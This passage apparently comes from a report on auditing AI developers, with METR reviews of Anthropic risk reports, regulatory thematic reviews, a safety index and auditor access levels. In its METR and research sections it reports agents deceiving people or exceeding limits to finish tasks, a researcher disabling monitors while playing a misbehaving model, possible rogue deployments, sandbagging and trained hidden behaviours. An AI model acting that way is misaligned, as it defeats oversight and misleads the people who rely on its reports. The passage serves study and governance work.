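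Operating failures can go unnoticed for months. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's reading of the company's second risk report, cites an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic did not notice the gap at the time, and an auditor who had only read about the classifier in a policy would not have noticed it either.

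American auditing standards list four ways to test a control, from the weakest evidence to the strongest: asking staff about it, watching them carry it out, inspecting the records, and repeating it independently. Asking staff is never enough by itself. At Larkfield, the strongest test would be to check independently whether the results the committee saw met the policy's requirements.

Auditors rarely have time to inspect every record, so they take a sample. Suppose that Larkfield made several hundred releases in a year, most of them small updates, and that 5% went out without sign-off. The auditors pick 25 at random. Each has a 95% chance of being in order, so the chance that all of them are in order is

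0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

More than a quarter of such audits would find no breach at a company that breaks its own rule once in every twenty releases.

| Releases sampled | Chance of seeing no breach if 5% skipped sign-off | Chance of seeing no breach if 1% skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 25 | 28% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | almost 0 | 5% |

By the same formula that applies to clean test results, if the auditors check 25 releases and find no breach, the breach rate could still plausibly be as high as about 11%. The auditors could take a bigger sample, but they can often do better by looking where breaches are likely. Teams skip sign-offs when they are in a hurry. If the auditors choose 25 releases that went out just after a competitor's launch, and one in five such releases skipped sign-off, the chance of missing every breach falls to 0.4%. However, the auditors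 can't use a sample chosen this way to estimate the overall breach rate. Major model launches are few enough that the auditors should check them all.

When auditors find a breach, such as a product launched without the required committee approval, they have to find out why it happened. If someone forgot a form, the fix is a reminder or a better form. But if the head of sales ordered the launch, the committee has less power than the policy suggests, and the auditors have to reconsider every other control that depends on the committee.

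METR did very little of this kind of testing in its reviews. During the pilot, it considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's collection of recorded bad behaviour by AI agents, but decided against it because the behaviours did not match what the monitors were meant to detect. In the Opus 4.6 review, it sensibly advised Anthropic to test its own review processes by trying to defeat them. Readers of METR's reviews still learn much more about Anthropic's reasoning than about whether its controls operated from day to day.

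### Corrections, grades and the verdict

Before publishing, auditors show the company a draft so that it can correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have this chance without gaining influence over the conclusions, but corrections and attempts at influence are hard to separate in practice. Larkfield would be correcting a fact if it produced minutes showing that the committee met on an earlier date, but it would be bargaining over the auditors' judgment if it objected that "late" is an unfair word. To protect their independence, auditors can record every change and who asked for it.

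During the pilot, Anthropic revised its risk report while METR revised its review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic then fixed many of them, and the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. The fixes improved the risk report, but the published review mostly describes the corrected version.

Anthropic had the right to check METR's text before publication and made no changes. METR had an informal understanding that the check was there to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. Such an understanding may not hold when a company strongly dislikes a review. Anthropic also redacted parts of its own report, and METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some detail about how it had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between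 Opus 4 and an earlier model, but METR could not directly verify the estimates of computing power behind that argument.

The auditors then decide how much each finding matters. In accounting, an error is *material* if it could reasonably change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts. The size of the error is only one factor. At Larkfield, twenty skipped sign-offs for spelling corrections may be immaterial, but one skipped sign-off for a model that can help with cyberattacks is material, even if it is the only one in 400 releases. Small lapses can also be material together, for example when they all come from the same manager's habit of launching on Friday evenings.

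METR's grades are a scale of materiality:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the risk report's main conclusion.
- A significant issue makes a claim meaningfully less certain but leaves the main conclusion standing.
- A critical issue is likely to change the main conclusion.

METR found no critical issues in the pilot. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might reason towards bad ends "instinctually", without writing the reasoning down, and that Anthropic's tests might not detect this. METR still agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, partly because the model was not very capable.

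This way of grading can understate governance problems. When a model is too weak to do much harm, almost no flaw in the argument would overturn the conclusion that it is safe. Flaws caused by poor work may therefore never be graded as critical, even though the same work could be disastrous with a stronger model.

The audit ends with a conclusion. Financial auditors have four standard ones: the accounts are fair, they are fair except for a stated problem, they are not fair, or the auditor could not get enough evidence to say. AI auditors have no agreed set. They need at least to distinguish a claim that is probably true from a claim that the company has shown to be true, which the four financial conclusions do not express well.

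### The later reviews

In February 2026, Anthropic sent METR the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6, including five passages that the public could not read, and a draft of its own internal review. Anthropic then answered more than two dozen questions. It could veto publication of METR's review or redact sensitive information from it, though METR could disclose that redactions had been made. In the end, METR reworded its description of one minor issue because the original revealed too much about how Anthropic's training had changed. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions, not a veto.

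METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and had two major objections. Anthropic had tested the model's alignment with artificial scenarios that the model could probably recognise as artificial, and had not studied in depth how recognising them affected its behaviour. Anthropic also had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

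Some of the evidence stayed private. Anthropic told METR that one experiment on completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention had flaws in its method and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

Anthropic revised its report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published a review of each version, listed the issues it had removed and told readers to prefer the first. This was an improvement on the pilot because anyone can see what Anthropic fixed after METR objected.

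METR's next review, in May 2026, was harsher. It covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development in any field was very low. METR had non-public material from Anthropic, including some from an earlier review. It found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic's staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it could do all of it.

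METR agreed with Anthropic because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. METR then assessed the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion.

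Of the findings in these reviews, this one is closest to the purpose of a governance audit. A company that reaches the right answer on poor evidence might reach the same answer about a model that is dangerous. METR's agreement could reassure someone deciding whether to worry about Opus 4.6, but the miscounted survey was more relevant to deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next risk report.

In its next report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work for METR "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could again veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and its feedback led to minor changes that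 did not affect the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low. METR's review appeared on 20 October, more than two months after the report, too late to improve the version that most people read.

METR therefore had less access in October 2026 than in the pilot a year earlier, although the models had become much more capable. In November it published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had far more access. The review again accepts that the risks were low but finds it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

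### When a sound finding misleads

An auditor can be right about one model and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues name four kinds of what they call *abstraction error*, which is treating a part, or a simplified version, as if it were enough to judge the whole.

*Portfolio blindness* means overlooking the company's other models. Larkfield's engineers already use a stronger model that no outsider has seen, so even a faultless audit of the released model would miss what may be the company's biggest risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses this partly through notes on how it covers unreleased models and a section on models other than the two it focuses on.

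*Configuration drift* occurs when the system changes after the audit. Larkfield may loosen a filter in April that the auditors approved in March. Arguments based on an earlier model can fail for a similar reason. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to make dangerous goals very unlikely. METR, which had private information about the changes in training, thought they were too large for the older model's behaviour to provide much reassurance. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically if any condition fails. For Larkfield, one condition might be that nobody has changed the model or its filters.

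The third error is to assume that a system is safe if each of its parts is safe. Anthropic's hacking incidents show the problem. Developers often turn off a model's hacking safeguards for a test, which is reasonable on a sealed network. They also reasonably let models with working safeguards use the internet. In the four incidents, a configuration mistake gave internet access to models without those safeguards, which had been told they were in a simulation with no connection. An auditor who had read the plans for the model and the test network separately could have approved both.

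*Mismatched security boundaries* arise when auditors check the defences around one location but the asset being protected is also kept elsewhere. Larkfield might guard its model in its own data centre but keep a copy with a contractor. METR raised a version of this problem in the Opus 4.6 review. Part of Anthropic's case assumed that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic. METR wanted Anthropic to state the assumption so that people would know to revisit the conclusion if the assumption stopped being true.

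Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits will concentrate on particular areas, provided that other audits cover the rest. Problems arise when people infer more from a narrow audit than it supports, and a company has a strong incentive to let its customers do so.

### What an ISO certificate covers

Companies can already pay to have their management of AI certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to direct its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to address them, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists controls to consider, and the organisation must state which ones it applies and justify leaving out the others.

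Certification covers several steps of a governance audit. The certifier first checks whether the company's documents and plans are ready, then does some testing to see whether the company follows them in practice. It returns every year to check part of the system, and the certificate runs for three years. A customer can reasonably infer from the certificate that the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks and has a routine for dealing with them.

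An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't mean that any model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and no score it must reach. Each company decides how much risk it will accept, so two companies with very different risk tolerances can both pass. The certificate also covers only the scope written on it, which may be one product or one division, so portfolio blindness is a danger here too.

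ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems by specifying what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. An accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent to issue these certificates. AI companies cannot be certified under ISO/IEC 42006, and a certifier's compliance with it is not evidence about its clients' models.

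Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Sixteen months later, METR found that the company had not adequately supported a claim about catastrophic risk. These results are compatible because a certifier would check that Anthropic had a process for assessing its risks, whereas METR read one of the assessments and checked whether its argument supported the claim.

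## Thematic assessments: examining one issue across several organisations

Thematic assessors put the same questions to several organisations, so they can find out how common a weakness is and what better companies do instead, which an audit of one company can't show. But they examine each organisation in less depth. METR spent about ten weeks reviewing one Anthropic report, and a team that spread ten weeks over five companies would have two weeks for each.

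### How assessors run one

Assessors begin with a theme narrow enough that they can compare the answers, such as what each company tests after updating its hiring tool and who sees the results. If they asked five companies about "responsible AI" instead, the answers would cover different subjects.

The right sample depends on what the assessors want to know. To estimate how common a weakness is across an industry, they need to examine every company in it or a random selection. To find out what can go wrong, or what good practice looks like, they can choose companies where they expect to see it. Financial regulators reviewing AI have tended to hand-pick firms. If they find a weakness at 8 of 20 hand-picked firms, they can't conclude that 40% of the industry has it.

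In a thematic assessment, the assessor asks every organisation the same questions about the same period and defines the key terms. *Beware the gap* (2024), a review of financial firms by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), shows why definitions matter. Most firms told ASIC that most of their models ran with a "human in the loop". For some models, this meant that a person made each decision with the model's help, but for others it meant only that someone tested the model from time to time.

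Assessors also have to check the answers. If Larkfield says that it retests after every update, they can ask for the dates of its last three updates and the test results from each. They may also run their own tests. Sometimes a request for documents exposes gaps in an organisation's records. One firm in ASIC's review kept a central register of its models and discovered, while preparing its answer, that some models were missing from it.

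When assessors compare answers, they should distinguish between "no", "no answer" and "yes, but we have no evidence". METR criticised Anthropic for counting one missing survey answer as a "no", and assessors can easily make the same mistake with a whole company.

Finally, the assessors publish their findings, with or without naming the organisations, and follow up. They may send each organisation the findings about it and ask months later what it has fixed. To measure change across the group, they have to ask the same questions again.

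### Three reviews from 2024

ASIC chose 23 licensed firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice that it thought most likely to be using AI. It asked each firm to list the uses that affected consumers as of December 2023 and to send its policies and plans. The firms listed 624 uses. Where a firm had many, ASIC picked some to examine in detail. In June 2024 it met 12 of the firms to clarify their answers.

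Only 12 of the 23 firms had AI policies that mentioned fairness or a related idea, and only 10 had policies that covered telling customers about AI. None appeared to have a specific way for customers to challenge a decision that involved AI. ASIC then compared how much each firm used AI with how well it governed that use.

| Use of AI | Maturity of governance | Firms | ASIC's view |
|---|---|---|---|
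| Significant | Low | 2 | Greatest risk |
| Significant | High | 8 | Aligned, but under pressure as use grows |
| Low | Low | 9 | Little risk for now |
| Low | High | 4 | Least risk |

ASIC expected the heaviest users of AI to have the most mature governance, and most did. An auditor at either of the two exceptions would have found the weak governance, but would not have known that eight other heavy users governed their AI better.

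The comparison also gave ASIC examples of good practice. Two firms used models to predict whether borrowers would default. When an outside supplier recalibrated one firm's scores, the firm noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing". That excuse is harder to accept because the other firm spotted unexpected scores in its weekly monitoring, traced the cause and checked whether the error had affected any customers.

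ASIC reported that 57% of the uses were less than two years old or still in development. But three of the 23 firms each listed more than 100 uses, so they account for at least 303 of the 624, or nearly half. The 57% may therefore be more representative of those three firms than of the other 20. Counts of firms don't have this problem. ASIC also didn't test how any model treated consumers, so a firm with mature governance could still have been using an unfair model.

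The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) aimed to collect good practice rather than count failings. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) describes what MAS saw at selected, unnamed banks in mid-2024. For example, most of the banks kept an inventory of where they used AI and what they had approved each system to do, which helped them stop staff from using a model for something else and which other banks could copy. But the paper mostly refers to "most banks" or "some banks" and gives few numbers, so readers can learn little from it about how common any weakness was.

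MAS has since proposed guidelines that set expectations for managing AI risk. They build on the review, according to *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), kept more depth by auditing organisations individually. Between August 2023 and May 2024 it audited consenting developers and providers of AI recruitment tools, covering the same ten areas at each. Its auditors read policies, interviewed staff and examined design documents. Each organisation received its own report, and the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) summarised their common findings.

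Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. Several providers guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to check their tools for bias. The ICO considered the guesses too inaccurate for this, so a biased tool could pass its provider's test. One organisation's privacy notice said that it kept candidates' profiles for a year, but the ICO could not have learned from the notice alone that the organisation restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, and so kept most profiles indefinitely.

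The organisations accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations and partly accepted the rest. Accepting a recommendation takes little effort, so the ICO went back to the organisations with the most serious outstanding problems and looked at evidence of progress. It confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" its recommendations, but not that they had fixed the problems.

### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

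All three reviews describe systems that are now old. In mid-2024, MAS found that banks were using generative AI to help their staff, but not yet to deal directly with customers. By late 2025 that had changed, at least in Australia. APRA, which supervises the financial soundness of Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of the largest and found that all were adopting AI (APRA, 2026). They were moving from internal uses to ones customers would notice, and many were trying it on insurance claims and loan applications.

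APRA found that governance had not kept up and that boards relied too much on presentations from the companies selling the AI. Few firms monitored their models continuously, although models can get worse over time. Some firms depended heavily on a single AI provider, and few had tested how they would replace a critical provider.

ASIC warned in 2024 that the gap between the use of AI and its governance would probably widen. APRA's findings fit that prediction but can't confirm it, because APRA used its own questions and sample. Asking the same 23 firms ASIC's questions again would be a much better test. ASIC's 2026 letter to the industry dealt with cyber threats instead, and the law firm Mallesons reports that ASIC told firms to put the letter before their boards. APRA said it was planning reviews of individual firms and more thematic work, and would pursue enforcement where appropriate.

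After examining companies that supply recruitment tools, the ICO turned to the employers that use them. More than 30 employers agreed to talk to it for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. The ICO concluded that many were probably letting software make some decisions about candidates without meaningful human involvement. British law requires extra safeguards for such decisions, and the ICO's evidence suggested that employers didn't have enough of them.

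This problem would be hard to find by auditing the supplier. Even if Larkfield designed its tool as an aid for recruiters, a busy employer could still reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. The ICO said that it had not carried out an audit or investigation, but it still wrote to the employers concerned. According to the ICO's *Next steps*, the letters set a date for improvements, and 16 employers had already confirmed that they would act. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) also advises employers to ask developers about their bias tests and to consider checking for bias every month.

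### METR's assessment of four frontier developers

METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026, after getting access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report examined the risk of AI agents secretly running on their own, which METR calls a "rogue deployment". METR needed the companies' agreement for the report, and Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that advised METR, lists negotiating agreements as part of its work.

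METR divided the theme into three questions: what the companies' internal agents could do, whether the agents would attempt something harmful, and whether the safeguards would stop them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence on each.

METR judged the agents' ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used agents. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at acting unnoticed.

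For the second question, METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports and cheating in its own tests. It rated each on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much the agent had tried to hide. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

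The safeguards were of mixed quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher's notes were hidden from the monitors, which can read a model's written reasoning. METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the notes, and concluded that fooling them would be very hard for the models of the time.

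METR found it plausible that agents had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Working with four companies gave METR more incidents to learn from than any one of them could have supplied, but METR spread its effort unevenly across them. The summary describes a weeks-long attack on the monitors only at Anthropic, so readers can't tell whether monitors at Google, Meta or OpenAI would have done better. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If one of those statements were wrong, METR's confidence in monitoring would be too high for that company.

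METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026, and proposes questions on alignment, control and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The questions on alignment and control roughly match questions from the first exercise, so METR could show whether the answers are changing.

### Transluce's mental-health tests

The non-profit lab Transluce tested how chatbots respond to users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), it simulated more than 50,000 such conversations and scored each model on 14 kinds of behaviour. Because the scores are based on the models' behaviour, a company can't improve them by describing its policies well.

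Simulated users may not talk like real ones, so Transluce asked for help. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulations more realistic. Not sharing the chats themselves protected users' privacy, but it meant Transluce had to trust the companies' descriptions of how people use their products.

Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. Most still helped too readily with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the user showed signs of distress. Often a model urged the user to seek support and provided the note or story in the same answer. A test that only checked for a helpline number would have passed many of these answers. The problem is hard to attribute to one company's mistake because most models had it.

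Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026) gives the number of model versions as 77. If Transluce divided its 50,000 conversations evenly among them, each version had about 650. By the formula for clean results, a model that never encouraged suicide in 650 independent conversations could still do so in almost 0.5% of similar ones. The conversations are good evidence about the general trend, but much weaker evidence that any particular model is safe.

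Scoring is also difficult because someone has to decide what counts as a safe answer. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the human experts who rate chatbots' answers for AI developers rarely agree. Results also depend on which question an assessment addresses. In November 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rated the risk to teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support as "unacceptable". This is consistent with Transluce's finding of progress, because chatbots can improve a lot and still be unsuitable for a teenager in crisis.

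Transluce plans to release its tools by the end of 2026. Others could then rerun the tests on new models or replace any scoring rules they disagree with.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is about as broad as a thematic assessment can be. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices in general. The index's Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection.

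Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a grade from A to F in the domains they knew about. They graded against fixed standards, not on a curve. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

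| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This may be because careful companies are more likely to answer surveys. But answering also helps a company's grade, because the answers count as evidence and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. We can't tell from the table how much each of these affected the ranking.

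The index ranked Anthropic first, but it is more useful for showing failings that many companies share. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain danger limits. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

Changes between editions are harder to interpret. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but the institute had also added an expert and indicators for military use and major safety incidents. These changes may explain some of the fall.

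### How weights decide a ranking

Anyone who combines several scores into one has to decide how much each counts. Suppose an index scores two companies out of 100 on disclosure (what they tell the public) and practice (what they do). Company A scores 80 for disclosure and 40 for practice. Company B scores 50 for disclosure and 65 for practice.

| Weight on practice | Company A | Company B | Leader |
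|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68 | 54.5 | A |
| 50% | 60 | 57.5 | A |
| 70% | 52 | 60.5 | B |

Neither company's conduct changes between rows. If w is the weight on practice, A's total is 80 − 40w and B's is 50 + 15w. The totals are equal when 55w = 30, so B leads whenever practice counts for more than about 54.5%. Equal weights also determine the ranking, though they may look neutral, because they put A ahead by 60 to 57.5.

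The six domains of the AI Safety Index count equally, even though one has ten indicators and three have only four. Anthropic leads in five of the six, so it would stay first under most sensible weights. But Z.ai scores only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which has the better governance grade, so giving governance slightly more weight could reverse their order.

Publishers can print the separate scores and let readers choose their own weights. The institute does this for the domains, but each expert privately decided how to weight the indicators within each domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. An expert who opposes such a ban could reasonably give this indicator no weight without readers knowing.

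How much a company discloses also affects its scores for practice. The institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index largely avoids this problem because it is designed to measure only transparency, but a high score therefore doesn't show whether a company behaves well.

### Absent companies, unchecked answers and missing names

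Companies that expect to do badly have good reason to avoid a voluntary assessment. If assessors invite 20 companies, 12 take part and 3 of those have a weakness, the rate among participants is 25%. The true rate among all 20 could be anywhere from 15% (3 of 20), if none of the other eight has the weakness, to 55% (11 of 20), if all eight do. An honest assessor would report that range and name the companies that refused.

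Assessors can also assess a company without its consent. The Future of Life Institute used public evidence to grade the four companies that ignored its survey, and anyone can test a chatbot that is on sale. Neither method works for what METR studied, because outsiders can't see the agents that a company runs internally. Readers can infer little about xAI or DeepSeek from METR's four participants. A regulator with the legal power to demand documents is much better placed to assess companies that don't volunteer.

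Companies that do take part can give true but incomplete answers. When ASIC asked firms about the risks of particular AI uses, very few mentioned algorithmic bias. When it asked about bias specifically, more could show that they had dealt with it, and one said it didn't test for it. If ASIC had stopped at the first round, it would have judged some firms too harshly and missed the one with a clear gap. Follow-up questions take little effort, but assessors still have to rely on the company's word. The ICO's auditors went further by interviewing staff and reading system documents. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

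Regulators often leave out names to encourage frankness, and this seems to work. One firm in effect told ASIC that it had used a credit model it couldn't explain, which a bank would be unlikely to volunteer under its own name. But customers can't act on an anonymous finding. An employer that reads that some recruitment tools filter out candidates by protected characteristics doesn't learn whether it has bought one, and the provider loses no sales. Regulators partly compensate with private reports, deadlines and the threat of enforcement. A non-profit can't impose any of these. Anonymity would also give frontier developers little protection, because there are so few of them that readers could often guess which company an assessor meant.

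## Access to non-public information, and how much confidence it buys

Outside auditors can see a company's products and publications, but they usually see other information only if the company chooses to share it. What they can conclude depends heavily on the access the company gives them.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor check

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training. When a user asks a question, the model combines the text with its weights to calculate further numbers, called activations, and finally a probability for each possible next piece of text. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by how much of this an auditor can reach:

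- With black-box access, auditors send inputs to the model and read its outputs.
- With grey-box access, they also see some internals, such as activations or the probabilities of different outputs.
- With white-box access, they have everything, including the weights. They can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, and calculate gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output.

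Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access to mean access to information about how a company built and runs a model, such as its code, training data and the company's own test results. Auditors of a whole company also need to see records of its decisions, incidents and computing use, and to talk to its staff.

| What auditors can use | A claim they can check | What they still take on trust |
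|---|---|---|
| The public product | It refuses requests for hacking help | What the model could do if its safeguards failed |
| The model with safeguards off, and its written reasoning | It fails at a certain attack even without safeguards | That it tried its best |
| Activations | It did not treat the tests as tests | That the tools interpret the activations correctly |
| Weights, with permission to fine-tune | A dangerous ability is gone and not merely hidden | That other training would not bring the ability back |
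| Training data and records | It did not train on the test questions | That the records are complete |
| Logs | A filter checked every request last month | That nobody altered the logs |
| Incident reports | The company had no serious incidents | That staff noticed and reported them all |
| Decision records and interviews | The safety committee approved a launch beforehand | That the committee saw accurate results |
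| Records of computing use | The company trained no other large model | That the records cover every chip it used |

People draw the boundaries between these terms differently. Casper and colleagues count output probabilities as grey-box access, but Brundage and colleagues include them in their lowest, black-box level. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for logs and records of agents' actions, which are outside the model. An audit report is therefore clearer if it lists what the auditors could see and do.

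### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in a January 2024 paper that outside auditors of leading models did not have enough access for a rigorous audit. At the time, auditors relied on black-box access and a little extra information, such as the short summaries that companies publish with a model.

Black-box auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If Larkfield's chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer.

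Auditors with white-box access can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, and can fine-tune the model to see whether it still has a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

Activations could provide evidence that a model lacks a fault. Suppose auditors want to know whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, they can show only that it didn't do so in the conversations they tested. But if no program could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, they would have stronger evidence that the model wasn't adapting its answers to the user's politics.

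Google had taken the opposite view in 2021, when it told EU legislators that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because outputs show how a system really behaves, and discusses when auditors need more.

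How much confidence auditors can gain from a given level of access depends on the claim they are testing. Evaluators needed only black-box access to find the bias in Larkfield's hiring tool using paired CVs, though activations might help to explain it. Black-box access gives much weaker support for a claim that a general-purpose model will never help with a cyberattack, because auditors can't try every request.

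### What later experiments found

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared black-box and white-box tools directly. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting them. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

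With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied pieces of text, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models, but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. One activation-based tool, meant to push models towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

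These results suggest that white-box access doesn't automatically make an audit better. The access may still be useful, because the agent sometimes got good evidence from a tool and failed to use it, and a skilled human might have done better. The best tool also required more access than an ordinary chatbot offers, since it sent the model raw text without the usual chat format.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, training some of them to do worse on tests than they could, and a second team of human auditors had to work out which ones. The auditors classified one of the five correctly when they could question the models and examine their activations, and two when they could also train them.

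Training on even a single correct example brought out the full ability of every underperforming model. But training also improved some of the honest models, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This may not matter to auditors who only need to know how capable a model is. The experiment involved too few models to give a reliable success rate.

Altering a model can also help auditors predict how it will respond to ordinary users. According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), the success of some attacks on weights or activations correlates with the success of new attacks that use only text. White-box tests can therefore be informative even if the weights never leave the company.

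*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) refines the argument by separating access to the model from information about it and time to study it. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. White-box access would be of little use to evaluators who had no time to build tools for it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access with minimal information for minor updates, and white-box access with comprehensive information when a release decision depends on the result. They add that better access reduces false alarms, because evaluators can rerun tests and understand the results in context.

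Overall, this work supports Casper and colleagues' view of what auditors need permission to do, but gives less support to the claim that today's tools for reading activations make audits much more reliable.

### What logs and staff can add

Auditors can use records from outside the model to answer questions that testing the model could not. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

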